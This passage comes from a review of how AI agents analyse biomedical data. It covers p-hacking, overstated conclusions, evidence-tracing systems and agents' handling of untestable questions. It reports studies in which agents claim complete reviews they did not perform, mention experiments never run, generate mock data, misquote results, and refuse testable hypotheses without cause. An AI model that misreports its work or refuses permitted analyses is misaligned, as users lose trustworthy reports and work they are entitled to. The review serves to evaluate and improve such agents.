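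The p-values give a better hint of selection. Twelve of the 28 were below 0.001, but 13 fell between 0.02 and 0.044. If all the associations were real and each study had 80% power, only about four would fall between 0.02 and 0.05. The excess suggests that some of these papers report chance findings, but it cannot show whether analysts tried several models or left their null results unpublished.

The choice of survey years raises a similar suspicion. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the years available. Two papers tested the measure's link with diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. A researcher could have tried several ranges and kept the one with the best result, but might also have needed a variable that the survey collected only in certain years.

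*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and outcome as at least one other. The yearly count rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in a single year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. These papers are poor replications of one another because they use the same survey and often the same people.

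Neither study shows that AI caused the increase. Suchak and colleagues did not check whether the researchers had used a language model. The count jumped from about four to 33 in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Other explanations include software packages that download and analyse NHANES data automatically, and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. Local incentives may also have mattered, since 292 of the 316 papers from 2021 to 2024 had a lead author in China, compared with 2 of the 25 earlier papers.

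To test whether language models could contribute, Maupin and colleagues used them to reword existing papers. Each paper took about two hours, and a plagiarism checker raised no warning. The method therefore works, but the test does not show that the people behind the 411 papers used it. Maupin and colleagues say they cannot determine the mechanism from their counts. Even if chatbots wrote some of the text or code, these papers provide little evidence about what an agent chooses to report, because most of them predate agents that could reliably run a whole analysis.

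An NHANES paper can also be misleading without p-hacking. Three of the repeated papers reported that people with low vitamin D have more depression. Maupin and colleagues point to a more thorough analysis of the same survey, in which the association disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. An agent that ran only one standard regression, without those variables, could easily have reported the association too. The three simpler papers have received more citations than the thorough one, in a ratio of 30 to 2.

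Journals have responded to the papers without first establishing whether people or AI wrote them. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, describe how editors and reviewers can recognise formulaic submissions. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (2025) addresses similar problems with several public datasets. Suchak and colleagues also propose that data providers issue each user an account number that must appear in any publication, as UK Biobank does. If providers also logged each account's queries, reviewers would have some idea of how many associations a team had examined.

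### A test on clinical data

The two agents in Fa and Culjak's vitamin D demonstration produced the results they were told to find, without the refusals that Asher and colleagues saw. But the demonstration had only one run for each goal, and none with neutral instructions.

The separation between estimates and verdicts probably carries over to biomedicine, because clinical datasets often contain several outcomes, time points and patient groups, and an agent can emphasise whichever ones agree with the user. The agents' good behaviour under neutral instructions is a less reliable guide to biomedicine, because they had a single hypothesis and a plan. A biomedical user may instead ask which of 20 blood markers are linked to a disease, and an agent that lists only the significant ones is selecting for significance without any pressure to do so.

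A proper test would use unpublished patient records, so that the language models could not have learned the answer in training, and would shuffle the outcomes before each run to remove any real association. Researchers would randomly assign runs to instructions that were neutral, hinted at a preference for publishable results, openly asked for them or offered a reward for them, and would log every statistical model the agent fitted. They could ask about one named marker in half the runs and about all 20 markers in the other half.

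In the runs with one marker, a single valid analysis should give a significant result about 5% of the time. Detecting a rise to 10% with 80% power would take about 185 runs for each type of instruction, or roughly $310 at the $1.68 per analysis that Miao, Pritchard and Zou paid. The researchers should also run one fixed analysis on every shuffled dataset, because an unsuitable test can produce too many false positives even if the agent runs it only once. They would need to record the verdict separately from the p-value. Some datasets should contain a planted effect, since an agent that never finds anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

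## Whether written conclusions go beyond the computed results

An agent can run one sound analysis, with no pressure from the user, and still write a conclusion that its results do not justify. The table gives an invented example of each main kind of unsupported claim.

| Unsupported claim | What the analysis found | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| A number that no code produced | The survival model crashed before it gave a result | "The drug cut deaths by 28%" |
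| A correct number misread | Complications in 67% of patients with diabetes and 50% of those without, an odds ratio of 2 | "Diabetes makes complications twice as likely" |
| An association written as a cause | People who sleep less have higher blood pressure | "Short sleep raises blood pressure" |
| A subgroup result generalised | A drug eased joint pain in women over 65 | "The drug eases joint pain in adults" |
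| A non-significant result written as proof of no effect | No significant difference in a trial with 20 patients | "The treatment does not work" |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the diabetes example, the odds are 2 to 1 compared with 1 to 1, so they double while the risk rises by only a third. Misreadings like this are common, and misinterpreting a p-value was the most frequent cause of POPPER's failed runs.

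Tracing each number back to the code that computed it would expose the invented 28%, but not the errors in the other four claims, which describe correct numbers wrongly. To catch those errors, a checker has to know what an odds ratio means, whether the study randomised patients, who was in the dataset and how much statistical power the study had. The audit instructions in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) include one item for comparing reported values with the raw result files and a separate one for flagging unsupported conclusions.

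Tracing reported numbers back to computed results can also miss invented work that has no number attached. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes AI-written machine-learning papers that mention extra experiments the system never ran, even though its instructions forbade this. A biomedical equivalent would be writing "a sensitivity analysis gave similar results" when no such analysis was run.

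### Linking numbers to code

*Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024, *NEJM AI*) describes data-to-paper, an early system built around tracing. The system takes a dataset with a description and goes through 17 steps, from exploring the data to writing the paper section by section. Each step receives only selected outputs from earlier ones. Its result goes through fixed checks, and at some steps a second language model also reviews it.

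In the finished paper, a reader can click a number to reach the table it came from, then the output file behind the table, then the lines of code that produced the file. If the text converts a number, for instance from a coefficient to an odds ratio, a note gives the formula. The system can run alone in "autopilot" mode or with a person commenting on each step in "copilot" mode.

Ifargan and colleagues checked the papers by hand. The papers were generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest. On two simple datasets, an American health survey and Twitter interactions between members of Congress, eight of ten autopilot papers had no major error. Ten more papers repeated a published study of a policy change in a neonatal intensive care unit. All ten reproduced the analysis correctly, but two misinterpreted it, which affected the overall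 conclusion in one of them. From such results, the researchers estimate that the system handles simple cases reliably 80–90% of the time.

The system did much worse on harder tasks. Given two files on coronavirus infections in health workers, with uneven time intervals for each person, it merged the files wrongly or mishandled the intervals. About 15 short comments from a person were enough to get a sound paper. Another task was to predict how deep a breathing tube should go in a child. Errors appeared in 90% of autopilot papers when the system had to compare the full set of prediction models, but in only 10–20% when it had fewer to compare.

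The one faulty health-survey paper had a sound analysis and correct tables, but its conclusions went beyond what the data covered. Linking every number to the code would not have prevented this. The researchers also added the full set of links after these tests, so the 80–90% figure does not measure what the links contribute.

### Proof that the work was done

Newer agents still report work they have not done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80% of those runs, it claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. None of the tasks was biomedical, but an agent that screens 60 trial reports for a systematic review could mislead its user in the same way.

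*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Ruiying Chen, 2025) describes a system with two gates that require evidence before a task counts as done. Before any code runs, the first gate checks that the plan includes a run identifier, the expected measurements and the files the run will produce, and it rejects placeholders such as "TBD". Afterwards, the second gate queries MLflow, software that records machine-learning experiments, to check that the run exists, finished and saved those files.

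Chen tried three versions on eight machine-learning tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one run per task. With only prompts that told the agent to criticise its own work, all eight claims of success lacked evidence. Chen counts two false claims (25%) with the second gate alone and none with both gates. With both, seven tasks passed and the first gate blocked the eighth. The gates added about 8% to the running time.

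These figures exaggerate the benefit. The prompt-only agent did not have to save records, so missing records do not show that it skipped the work. In both cases that make up the 25%, the second gate had rejected the claim, and the first gate would only have prevented a wasted run. The zero follows from the rule, since a task cannot pass without the required files.

A report can also misquote files that do exist. In one of Chen's examples of a false claim, the report gives an accuracy of 94.3% when the results file has 76.2%. EviBound's published procedure can check that a measurement is in the record and falls within an allowed range, but it does not compare that measurement with the report. In biomedicine, EviBound would stop an agent from presenting a crashed survival analysis as finished, but not from calling an association a cause.

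### Evidence labels from a fixed rule

VERITAS deals with non-significant results, which EviBound ignores. Stoffl and colleagues designed it to test hypotheses about medical scans. Language models in the roles of lead investigator, imaging specialist and statistician plan the study, a separate program outlines the organ or tumour in each scan, and the statistician writes and runs the code. A fixed rule then turns the statistics into a label:

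| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Supported | p < 0.05 in the predicted direction |
| Refuted | p ≥ 0.05 with at least 80% power, or p < 0.05 in the opposite direction |
| Underpowered | p ≥ 0.05 with less than 80% power |
| Invalid | The data cannot test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed |

The power calculation uses the smallest effect that would matter, which the researchers set in advance. One hypothesis compared 13 brain-tumour patients who had a particular genetic change with 86 who did not. The test had only 38% power to detect an effect that size, so the system labels a non-significant result "underpowered", whereas a simpler system would have reported that there was no effect.

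"Refuted" is still too strong for some results, because even a test with 80% power can miss a real effect. An equivalence test would be a better basis for the label, because it requires the data to rule out every effect large enough to matter. The rule also does not account for confounding, which helps explain why it did poorly on CONFIRM's negative controls.

Stoffl and colleagues tested VERITAS ten times on each of 64 hypotheses about heart scans from 150 people and brain-tumour scans from 501. On the 59 testable hypotheses, its majority verdict was right 81.4% of the time with GPT-5.2, compared with 76.3% for the best single-model method, a difference of three hypotheses. With smaller open-weight models, the scores were 71.2% and 66.1%, also a difference of three hypotheses.

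The agents give a verdict of yes, no or inconclusive without seeing the label, so the researchers can measure how often the two disagree. With GPT-5.2, the overclaim rate, which counts "yes" verdicts without a "supported" label, was 20.0%. Publishing the label instead of the verdict would prevent these overclaims, but the label is unreliable if the code behind it is flawed. In some runs the code generated mock data instead of using the patients' measurements, and a number from such code would still link perfectly to its source.

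A correct verdict can also lack support. On the five hardest hypotheses, which required survival models or regressions with several variables, single-model methods gave the right verdict up to 92% of the time but never the right evidence label. All five hypotheses were true, so an agent that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on verdicts.

### Experts check Kosmos

The most useful expert audit is of Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific that alternates between data analysis and literature searches for up to 12 hours. Every statement in its reports cites code or a paper. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three reports without access to the cited code or papers.

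| Type of statement | Accurate | Count that fits the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

A gap this large between data analysis and interpretation would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.02), but with only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy of interpretations could be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. The scientists tried to reproduce the data analyses, but they judged interpretations only on whether the inference was reasonable, assuming the reported results were correct. An interpretation could therefore pass even if it rested on a faulty result. The literature score is far above the 22.0% for citation support in Brain Researcher's benchmark, which also counted claims that had no reference.

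One rejected interpretation concerned fats in mouse brains. Molecules with polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipid in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm, a statistically significant difference. Kosmos presented the difference as an adaptation to cold. The expert noted that the control mice fell in between and that such a small change might not protect the membrane. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to make "excessively strong claims" and suggest that it confuses statistical significance with scientific value.

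Errors in the data analysis can be just as serious. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between a membrane fat and another molecule, but the expert found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. With the correct values, the correlation was not significant. A typical Kosmos report has three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each, so at 79.4% accuracy a reader should expect about five wrong claims per discovery.

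Working independently of the company, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology by comparing the genes Kosmos chose with thousands of random ones. They judged one hypothesis well supported, one uncertain and one false. The hypothesis they judged false was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation. The data covered four cell lines and gave a correlation of −0.40. With four data points, even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of 0.083, so this test could not have supported the hypothesis, and the auditors were wrong to treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

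The well-supported hypothesis also needs more evidence. In 16 breast cancer cell lines, the activity of a gene called CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the radiation response. Only 0.39% of random genes had a correlation at least as strong, but that would be about 78 out of 20,000 genes, and Kosmos had picked CDO1 using the same data. New cell lines would provide a fairer test.

### Whether more capable models overstate less

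Several studies have compared models, each with its own measure of overstatement. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) scored the conclusions of literature reports. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another for evidence against it. A judge then rated the mismatch between the conclusion and the evidence from 1 to 5, where 3 or more means the conclusion is materially too strong. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) counted how many summaries of medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, such as "the drug reduces pain" without any mention of the patients studied. Only 20% of the original abstracts contained such a conclusion.

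| Study and measure | Less capable or older model | More capable or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Singha Roy and colleagues: conclusions materially too strong | GPT-5.6 Luna 28% | GPT-5.6 Sol 26% |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 5 56% | Claude Opus 5.5 50% |
| Smyth and colleagues: incomplete reviews reported misleadingly | GPT-5.6 Luna 96% | GPT-5.6 Sol 95% |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 5 83% | Claude Opus 5 59%, Claude Fable 5 75% |
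| Stoffl and colleagues: overclaim rate, single agent that revises its code | GPT-OSS-20B 26% | GPT-5.2 15% |
| Same, VERITAS | Open-weight models 7% | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini 20% |
| Peters and Chin-Yee: summaries with broad conclusions | Llama 2 51% | Llama 3.3 89% |
| Same | Claude 2 19% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40% |

Greater capability does not reliably reduce overstatement. In the literature reports, the developer mattered more than the size of the model, and Google's Gemini Deep Research did worst, overstating 85–93% of its conclusions. VERITAS had a higher overclaim rate with GPT-5.2 partly because it completed more of the difficult analyses, which gave it more results to overstate. The summaries date from March 2025 or earlier, and Peters and Chin-Yee used some models through a chat website and others through a programming interface, so their comparison is weak evidence about current models.

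Stronger models misled users less often in the file reviews overall because they finished more of them. Sol gave a misleading account in 56% of all its runs and Luna in 75%. But among incomplete reviews, Sol's accounts were hardly more likely than Luna's to disclose that the review was incomplete.

Models may need separate training to avoid overstating their conclusions. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026), models read investigation files and had to decide whether the evidence established a cause. Gemini named the right cause in 84% of cases, but only 9% of its answers were both right and free of overstatement. A model trained to leave unresolved cases open named the right cause in 56% of cases, and 43% of its answers were both right and free of overstatement. The training cut its overstatement rate from 97% to 35%. These rates depend on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers,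 the overstatement rate was 11% for the trained model and 55% for Gemini. In only 32% of the cases it left open did the trained model name the specific missing evidence, which a researcher would need to know to decide what to measure next.

Instructions help with some errors more than others. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) examined explanations that models wrote for personal sensor data. Prompts that limited what the models could infer reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than they reduced overconfidence. Simply asking for accuracy may even make conclusions broader. When Peters and Chin-Yee told DeepSeek to avoid inaccuracies, the share of its summaries with broad conclusions rose from 46% to 87%.

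### Human authors

Scientists overstate results too. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) note in *Generics in science communication* that scientists often write sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which omit how many people benefit and which ones. Readers can easily apply such sentences more widely than the evidence allows.

Peters and Chin-Yee collected expert summaries of 100 clinical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and had language models summarise the same articles. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, while the experts' summaries were not. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

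The paper's abstract misreads the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", the same error as in the diabetes example. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, that odds ratio would mean 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many. The study measured departures from the original text, including a change from past to present tense, but did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader wording.

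Even when read correctly, this comparison favours the humans because the experts were summarising other people's work for a digest and had little to gain from a stronger claim. Authors who write up their own results have careers and funding at stake. A fairer test would give agents and scientists the same computed results from an unpublished study, ask both to write the conclusions, and have reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote which.

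## Whether agents recognise questions the data cannot answer

If a dataset has no bearing on the question, even a carefully worded conclusion is unsupported. The agent should report that the question cannot be tested with these data and, ideally, name what is missing. It has to notice the problem without help, because code will often run and return a p-value even when the data do not suit the question.

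### Why a question can be untestable

| Reason | Invented example | What could make it testable |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | Does diet affect memory? The cohort never recorded diet | A cohort that did |
| Wrong population | Is a drug safe for children? The trial enrolled only adults | A trial with children |
| Too few cases | Does a mutation predict relapse? Three patients carry it | More carriers |
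| An effect the design cannot identify | Do vitamin pills prevent illness? The survey did not record why people take them | A randomised trial, or data on the reasons |
| A claim too vague to refute | Does inflammation "play a role" in depression? | A named marker, outcome and direction |

An agent can often spot a missing variable or the wrong population before running any code by reading the column list and the study's eligibility criteria. Vague claims are harder to catch because the agent can always find some analysis to run. The question about thermogenic patterns that a researcher gave Biomni was vague, and the data also lacked variables needed to answer it.

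With too few cases, sometimes no result could be significant. Suppose three patients carry a mutation and three do not. Even if all the carriers relapse and none of the others do, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives p = 0.10.

More patients would solve that problem, but they would not help if the design cannot identify the effect. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) distinguishes identification from estimation. An effect is identified if complete data on the whole population, together with the analyst's assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. Estimation means recovering that value from a limited sample.

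In an invented survey, 10% of 500 people who take a vitamin pill fall ill, compared with 20% of 500 who do not. The pill might halve the risk, or it might do nothing and the difference might come from frailty, which the survey did not record. If 100 of the pill takers and 300 of the others were frail, and 30% of frail people and 5% of everyone else fell ill, the percentages would be the same. Surveying a million people in the same way would measure both percentages more precisely but would not separate the two explanations. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) calls such explanations observationally equivalent.

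The survey does rule out some answers. It shows what happened to the 500 pill takers, but not what would have happened to the other 500 if they had taken the pill. The illness rate with everyone on the pill is therefore between 5%, if none of those other 500 would have fallen ill, and 55%, if all of them would have. By the same reasoning, the rate with nobody on the pill is between 10% and 60%. So the pill could lower the illness rate by as much as 55 percentage points or raise it by as much as 45. This range is too wide to guide anyone, but an agent could report it and say which assumptions would narrow it.

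### Untestable, no evidence or failed code

A researcher whose question is untestable with the available data needs other data, one whose test found no evidence may need a larger study or a new idea, and one whose code failed needs to fix the code. Systems often fail to distinguish these outcomes. POPPER entered p = 1 for a test it could not carry out, as if the test had run and found no evidence, and VERITAS labels both untestable questions and failed runs "invalid".

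A hypothesis with too few cases is on the border between being untestable and having no evidence, which is why CONFIRM has a power gate. But low power is a poor reason to refuse to run a test. In one example from Stoffl and colleagues, VERITAS had data on 30 healthy people and 30 patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease that enlarges and weakens the heart. It calculated only 48% power to detect a medium-sized difference in the share of blood the heart pumps out per beat, but ran the test anyway. The average was 18.6% in the patients and 61.2% in the healthy people (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻²⁹), a far larger difference than the power calculation had assumed.

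Agents can also fail to answer for reasons unrelated to the dataset, such as safety refusals or giving up too early. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 came last of four models on several benchmarks when refusals counted as wrong answers, and first when the scores covered only the questions it answered. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which has 25 long tasks based on recent biomedical studies, found that when a data source failed, models often did not look for another way to get the data. If a model then reported that the data were unavailable, it would look as if the dataset lacked a variable. Under the grading rules of *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when agents should hold back from acting, a system error does not count as a decision to abstain.

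### An agent system for Alzheimer's research

The largest test of refusals on a single biomedical cohort comes from Saichandran, Elzokm and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI for automated hypothesis testing in Alzheimer's disease and related dementias*. Their system, which the group has released as vkola-lab's *DiscoADRD*, tests hypotheses on 48,876 people from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, with 750 variables on each. One small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, plays four roles:

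1. The data preparation agent picks the variables relevant to the hypothesis and cleans them.
2. The planning agent chooses a method.
3. The scientist agent writes and runs the code.
4. The critic agent reviews the code and results, then either asks for changes or gives a verdict: null rejected, null not rejected or not testable.

The system can rule a hypothesis untestable if the data preparation agent finds no relevant variables, or if the critic decides during the analysis that the dataset is too limited. If the code crashes, the critic has to help fix it and is not allowed to give a verdict, which is a sensible way to keep failed code apart from untestable questions. However, the three verdicts add up to 100 in every experiment, so any hypothesis whose code never worked must also have received one of them.

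Saichandran and colleagues ran the system on 100 hypotheses from the dementia literature, using the full cohort and smaller samples from it. The table shows the average number of hypotheses that received each verdict over repeated runs, and the percentage supported among those the system tested.

| Participants | Supported | No evidence | Untestable | Supported, of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
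| 100 | 10.4 | 31.6 | 58.0 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 23.4 | 27.4 | 49.2 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 35.4 | 21.6 | 43.0 | 62% |
| 48,876 | 42.0 | 16.6 | 41.4 | 72% |

The untestable count probably fell as samples grew because the small samples had too few cases or nearly empty columns. Unrecorded variables cannot explain the fall, since the smaller samples came from the same dataset. With 48,876 participants, the data would also have supported many hypotheses that had no evidence at 100.

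In the full dataset, the problem is the opposite: even very weak associations become significant. In the paper's worked example, the agents tested whether alcohol consumption is associated with increased dementia risk. They checked each of five levels of drinking frequency for an association with progression to dementia and found p < 0.0001 for each. The associations were weak, with Cramér's V between 0.040 and 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a two-by-two table, a V of 0.04 reaches significance at the 0.05 level with about 2,400 people. With all 48,876, a V of 0.009 would be enough.

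The example also shows that a suitable-looking dataset can lead an agent to answer a different question. Cramér's V has no sign, so it cannot show whether drinkers had more dementia or less, yet the critic approved the direction of the effect. The chi-square tests did not adjust for age. The dataset had only one visit per person, chosen where possible from visits with a dementia diagnosis, so it is hard to tell whether the drinking came first. The data were reasonable for testing whether drinking and dementia are associated, but not whether drinking raises the risk.

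After a null result, the system can also try other variables and methods, using a summary of what has already failed. This builds p-hacking into the system unless someone corrects for the extra attempts, which may have helped some of the 42.0 supported hypotheses pass.

### Correct refusals and mistaken ones

Saichandran and colleagues chose the 100 hypotheses partly because they matched the cohort's variables, and excluded those that needed unavailable types of data. They treat the 41.4 untestable verdicts as a sign of prudence, but most of these verdicts were mistakes if the screening worked. If it didn't, the agents caught problems that the researchers had missed. The paper doesn't report checking the refused hypotheses against the list of variables, which would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

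Saichandran and colleagues also tested a negated version of each hypothesis. Negation does not change which variables a hypothesis needs, so one that is untestable for lack of data should stay untestable when negated. They describe the verdicts as consistent but give no figures. Even perfect consistency would not show that the refusals were right, since an agent could wrongly refuse both versions.

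As a control, they ran 100 hypotheses from other areas of medicine, such as cancer and infectious disease. On average, the system called 85.2 untestable, supported 7.6 and found no evidence for 7.2. (One chart gives 84.2 untestable, but the three figures add up to 100 only with 85.2.) The system may have been right to test the other 14.8, because the dementia cohort also holds general health data. For example, one hypothesis was that obesity increases the risk of sleep apnoea, and the cohort records both body mass index and diagnosed sleep apnoea.

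Their other example is much less convincing. They consider "Cholesterol-lowering diets reduce cardiovascular disease risk" testable because the cohort records high cholesterol, heart problems and relevant medication, and their agents also treated it as testable. None of these variables measures diet. A person can have low cholesterol because of genes or a statin, so an analysis of cholesterol and heart attacks does not test the effect of diet. The system should have refused this question.

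### BioDSA-1K

Older models did worse on *BIODSA-1K* (Wang, Danek and Sun, 2025), a test with known answers. It contains 1,029 hypotheses, each with a plausible counter-hypothesis, and 1,177 analysis plans from 329 publications linked to cBioPortal, a public database of cancer genomics. The data are large and messy, with an average of six tables per task and 879 columns per table. An agent had to answer true, false or non-verifiable, the last meaning that the dataset has no relevant variables or tables. None of these answers fits well when a dataset is relevant but has too few patients.

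Wang and colleagues compared five agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. CodeGen writes one block of code and then answers, while ReAct works in steps and can respond to what it finds. Each also has a "Reasoning" version that plans the analysis first. The table shows the lowest and highest error rates among the five agents for each type of publication.

| Type of publication | Type I error | Type II error |
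|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 8.2–10.7% | 9.4–16.4% |
| Genomics | 5.4–12.8% | 12.5–18.7% |
| Integrative | 6.6–12.2% | 10.7–19.1% |
| Molecular | 7.4–15.7% | 9.3–16.7% |
| Pan-cancer | 5.1–14.1% | 12.8–17.9% |
| Therapeutics | 8.3–15.7% | 12.2–18.1% |
| Translational | 6.0–14.3% | 11.0–16.1% |

These error rates are misleadingly low because an answer of "non-verifiable" counts as neither type of error. An agent that always gave that answer would have no errors.

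Agents could also answer "non-verifiable" simply because their code failed. When the CodeGen agents' code failed to run, they gave this answer in about 87% of cases. In the rest, they called the hypothesis false (about 8%) or true (about 5%) without any results to support the answer. CodeGen-Reasoning had the lowest Type I error for four of the seven types of publication, but 41.8% of its code failed. At the 87% rate, about 36% of all its answers would be "non-verifiable" because of failed code alone.

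The agents' analyses rarely matched the published ones. A language model judged how much of the evidence reported in each publication the agent had reproduced, and the scores were typically between 0.20 and 0.25 out of 1. Agents did better on simple counts than on clustering or survival analysis. Some of the mismatch may be because agents used different but defensible methods, but with scores this low, a correct verdict is weak evidence that the analysis was sound.

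To test refusals directly, Wang and colleagues paired 100 hypotheses from other publications with unrelated datasets. ReAct-Reasoning correctly answered "non-verifiable" for 92%, and CodeGen did so for 63% with GPT-4o and 57% with o3-mini. Code that looks for columns that do not exist is particularly likely to crash, and a crash usually produced the same answer, so some of these correct answers may have come from broken code.

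### The cost of both kinds of error

Suppose researchers give an agent 1,000 questions, 400 of them untestable. An agent that recognises 92% of the untestable questions would answer the other 32, while one that recognises 57% would answer 172. It also matters how many testable questions each agent refuses, but BioDSA-1K does not report this.

| Untestable questions caught | Testable questions refused | Untestable questions answered | Testable questions lost | Share of all answers that should have been refusals |
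|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0% | 32 | 0 | 5% |
| 92% | 10% | 32 | 60 | 6% |
| 92% | 40% | 32 | 240 | 8% |
| 57% | 0% | 172 | 0 | 22% |
| 57% | 10% | 172 | 60 | 24% |

The third row resembles how the Alzheimer's system would perform if most of its refusals on the dementia hypotheses were mistaken. About 39% of all its refusals would then be wrong. Mistaken refusals are hard to notice because they produce no p-value or conclusion to question. A researcher might drop a good idea, or spend years collecting information that the cohort data already included.

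Making a system more critical can lead it to reject more testable hypotheses as untestable. VERITAS normally uses a critic only while its agents write and run code. When Stoffl and colleagues extended the critic to planning and interpretation, it raised unfounded doubts about feasibility, and the agents marked some testable hypotheses as untestable or tested a substitute measure instead. With small open-weight models, the share of correct evidence labels fell from 63.4% to 53.2%. Mistaken refusals explain only part of this fall, because the critic also caused other problems, such as changing the type of test.

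BixBench, a biology benchmark, lets agents choose "insufficient information" in one version of its multiple-choice test. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) reports that its agent scored 55.1% with this option and 64.4% without it. The agent first wrote an open answer, and a second model then matched it to one of the choices. Neither score measures how well the agent recognises an unanswerable question, because every question has a correct answer among the other choices. Selections of "insufficient information" therefore mostly reflect unnecessary refusals and answers too unclear to match. Without the option, some forced guesses will be right, which inflates that score.

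### Nearly suitable data

A hypothesis from an unrelated study is easy to reject. If it concerns brain metastases and the dataset has only breast tumours, an agent can reject it by comparing a few names. The five untestable hypotheses in the VERITAS benchmark are also fairly easy. One needs blood pressure, which the heart dataset does not include. VERITAS identified these hypotheses as untestable in every run with GPT-5.2 and in 74% of runs with small open-weight models. A single open-weight model caught all of them, so dividing the work among several small models seems to have reduced accuracy. Because there were only five hypotheses and failed runs counted as correct refusals, these figures are weak evidence of how agents would handle harder cases.

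In practice, researchers are much more likely to give an agent a cohort with almost all the data they need than an unrelated dataset. The dementia cohort, for example, recorded cholesterol but not diet. The danger is that the agent will substitute the closest available variable for the missing one without saying so.

A fairer test would give an agent the same question with two versions of a dataset, only one of which contains enough information to answer it. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) used a similar design for multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Eight models answered 194 questions in two versions, one with the correct answer among the choices and one with a wrong answer in its place. In the second version, the only correct response was to abstain. The researchers could therefore measure unnecessary refusals and unjustified answers on the same questions.

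For an analysis agent, the second version could remove the diet column but keep cholesterol. In other pairs, researchers could cover the remaining reasons in the first table by dropping all the children from a trial, cutting a mutation group to three carriers, hiding a confounder or making the question vague. The agent would have to refuse and give the right reason. The researchers would need to count crashes separately and check that no other column could answer the question.

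### Effects that no amount of data can identify

The best recent evidence on the fourth reason comes from synthetic data. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generated datasets from known networks of cause and effect and wrote a story for each. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and an unrecorded soil property affects both. The agent receives the story and the data, and must either estimate the effect or abstain if the data cannot identify it. Abstaining when the effect is identifiable counts as a failure, so an agent cannot do well by always abstaining.

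Leban and colleagues also replaced some variables with noisy measurements. This made effects harder to estimate without changing which ones were identifiable, so the benchmark can test the effects of poor data separately from those of an unsuitable design. The noise harmed numerical estimates much more than yes-or-no decisions.

All 12 models could work out from the story what affected what, but they varied widely in how well they recognised what the data could identify. On a set of tasks modelled on real datasets, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the questions scored pass or fail, including those on which it should abstain. The weakest model, Gemma 4 26B, passed 59.2%. On a harder set, the figures were 90.4% and 47.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% on the first set, where its provider's safety filter blocked some tasks, and 85.4% on the second, from which the researchers had removed such tasks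 in advance.

Models that got nearly every identifiable effect right still abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it was not, usually on the basis of an instrument. An instrument changes who receives a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Distance to a clinic might serve as one if living nearby makes a treatment easier to get. But researchers can use it to directly estimate the treatment's effect only for people whose treatment depends on distance. Extending the result to all patients requires further assumptions, for example that the treatment works equally well for everyone.

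Some models' answers also varied from run to run. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, passed 82.4% of the yes-or-no questions in the first set at least once in three runs, but only 52.9% in all three. GPT-6 Astra passed 100% at least once and 94.1% in all three. For some models, running the agent several times and checking whether it ever abstains would therefore be an easy way to flag possible errors, though it would miss errors that a model makes every time.

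The stories in *CausalDS* describe the relevant causes, including those missing from the data. Biomedical researchers usually have to work out the causes themselves. An agent that reasons perfectly from a story could still fail to recognise that a drug's effect can't be identified from a hospital database if nobody tells it how doctors choose who gets the drug.

### Getting agents to refuse

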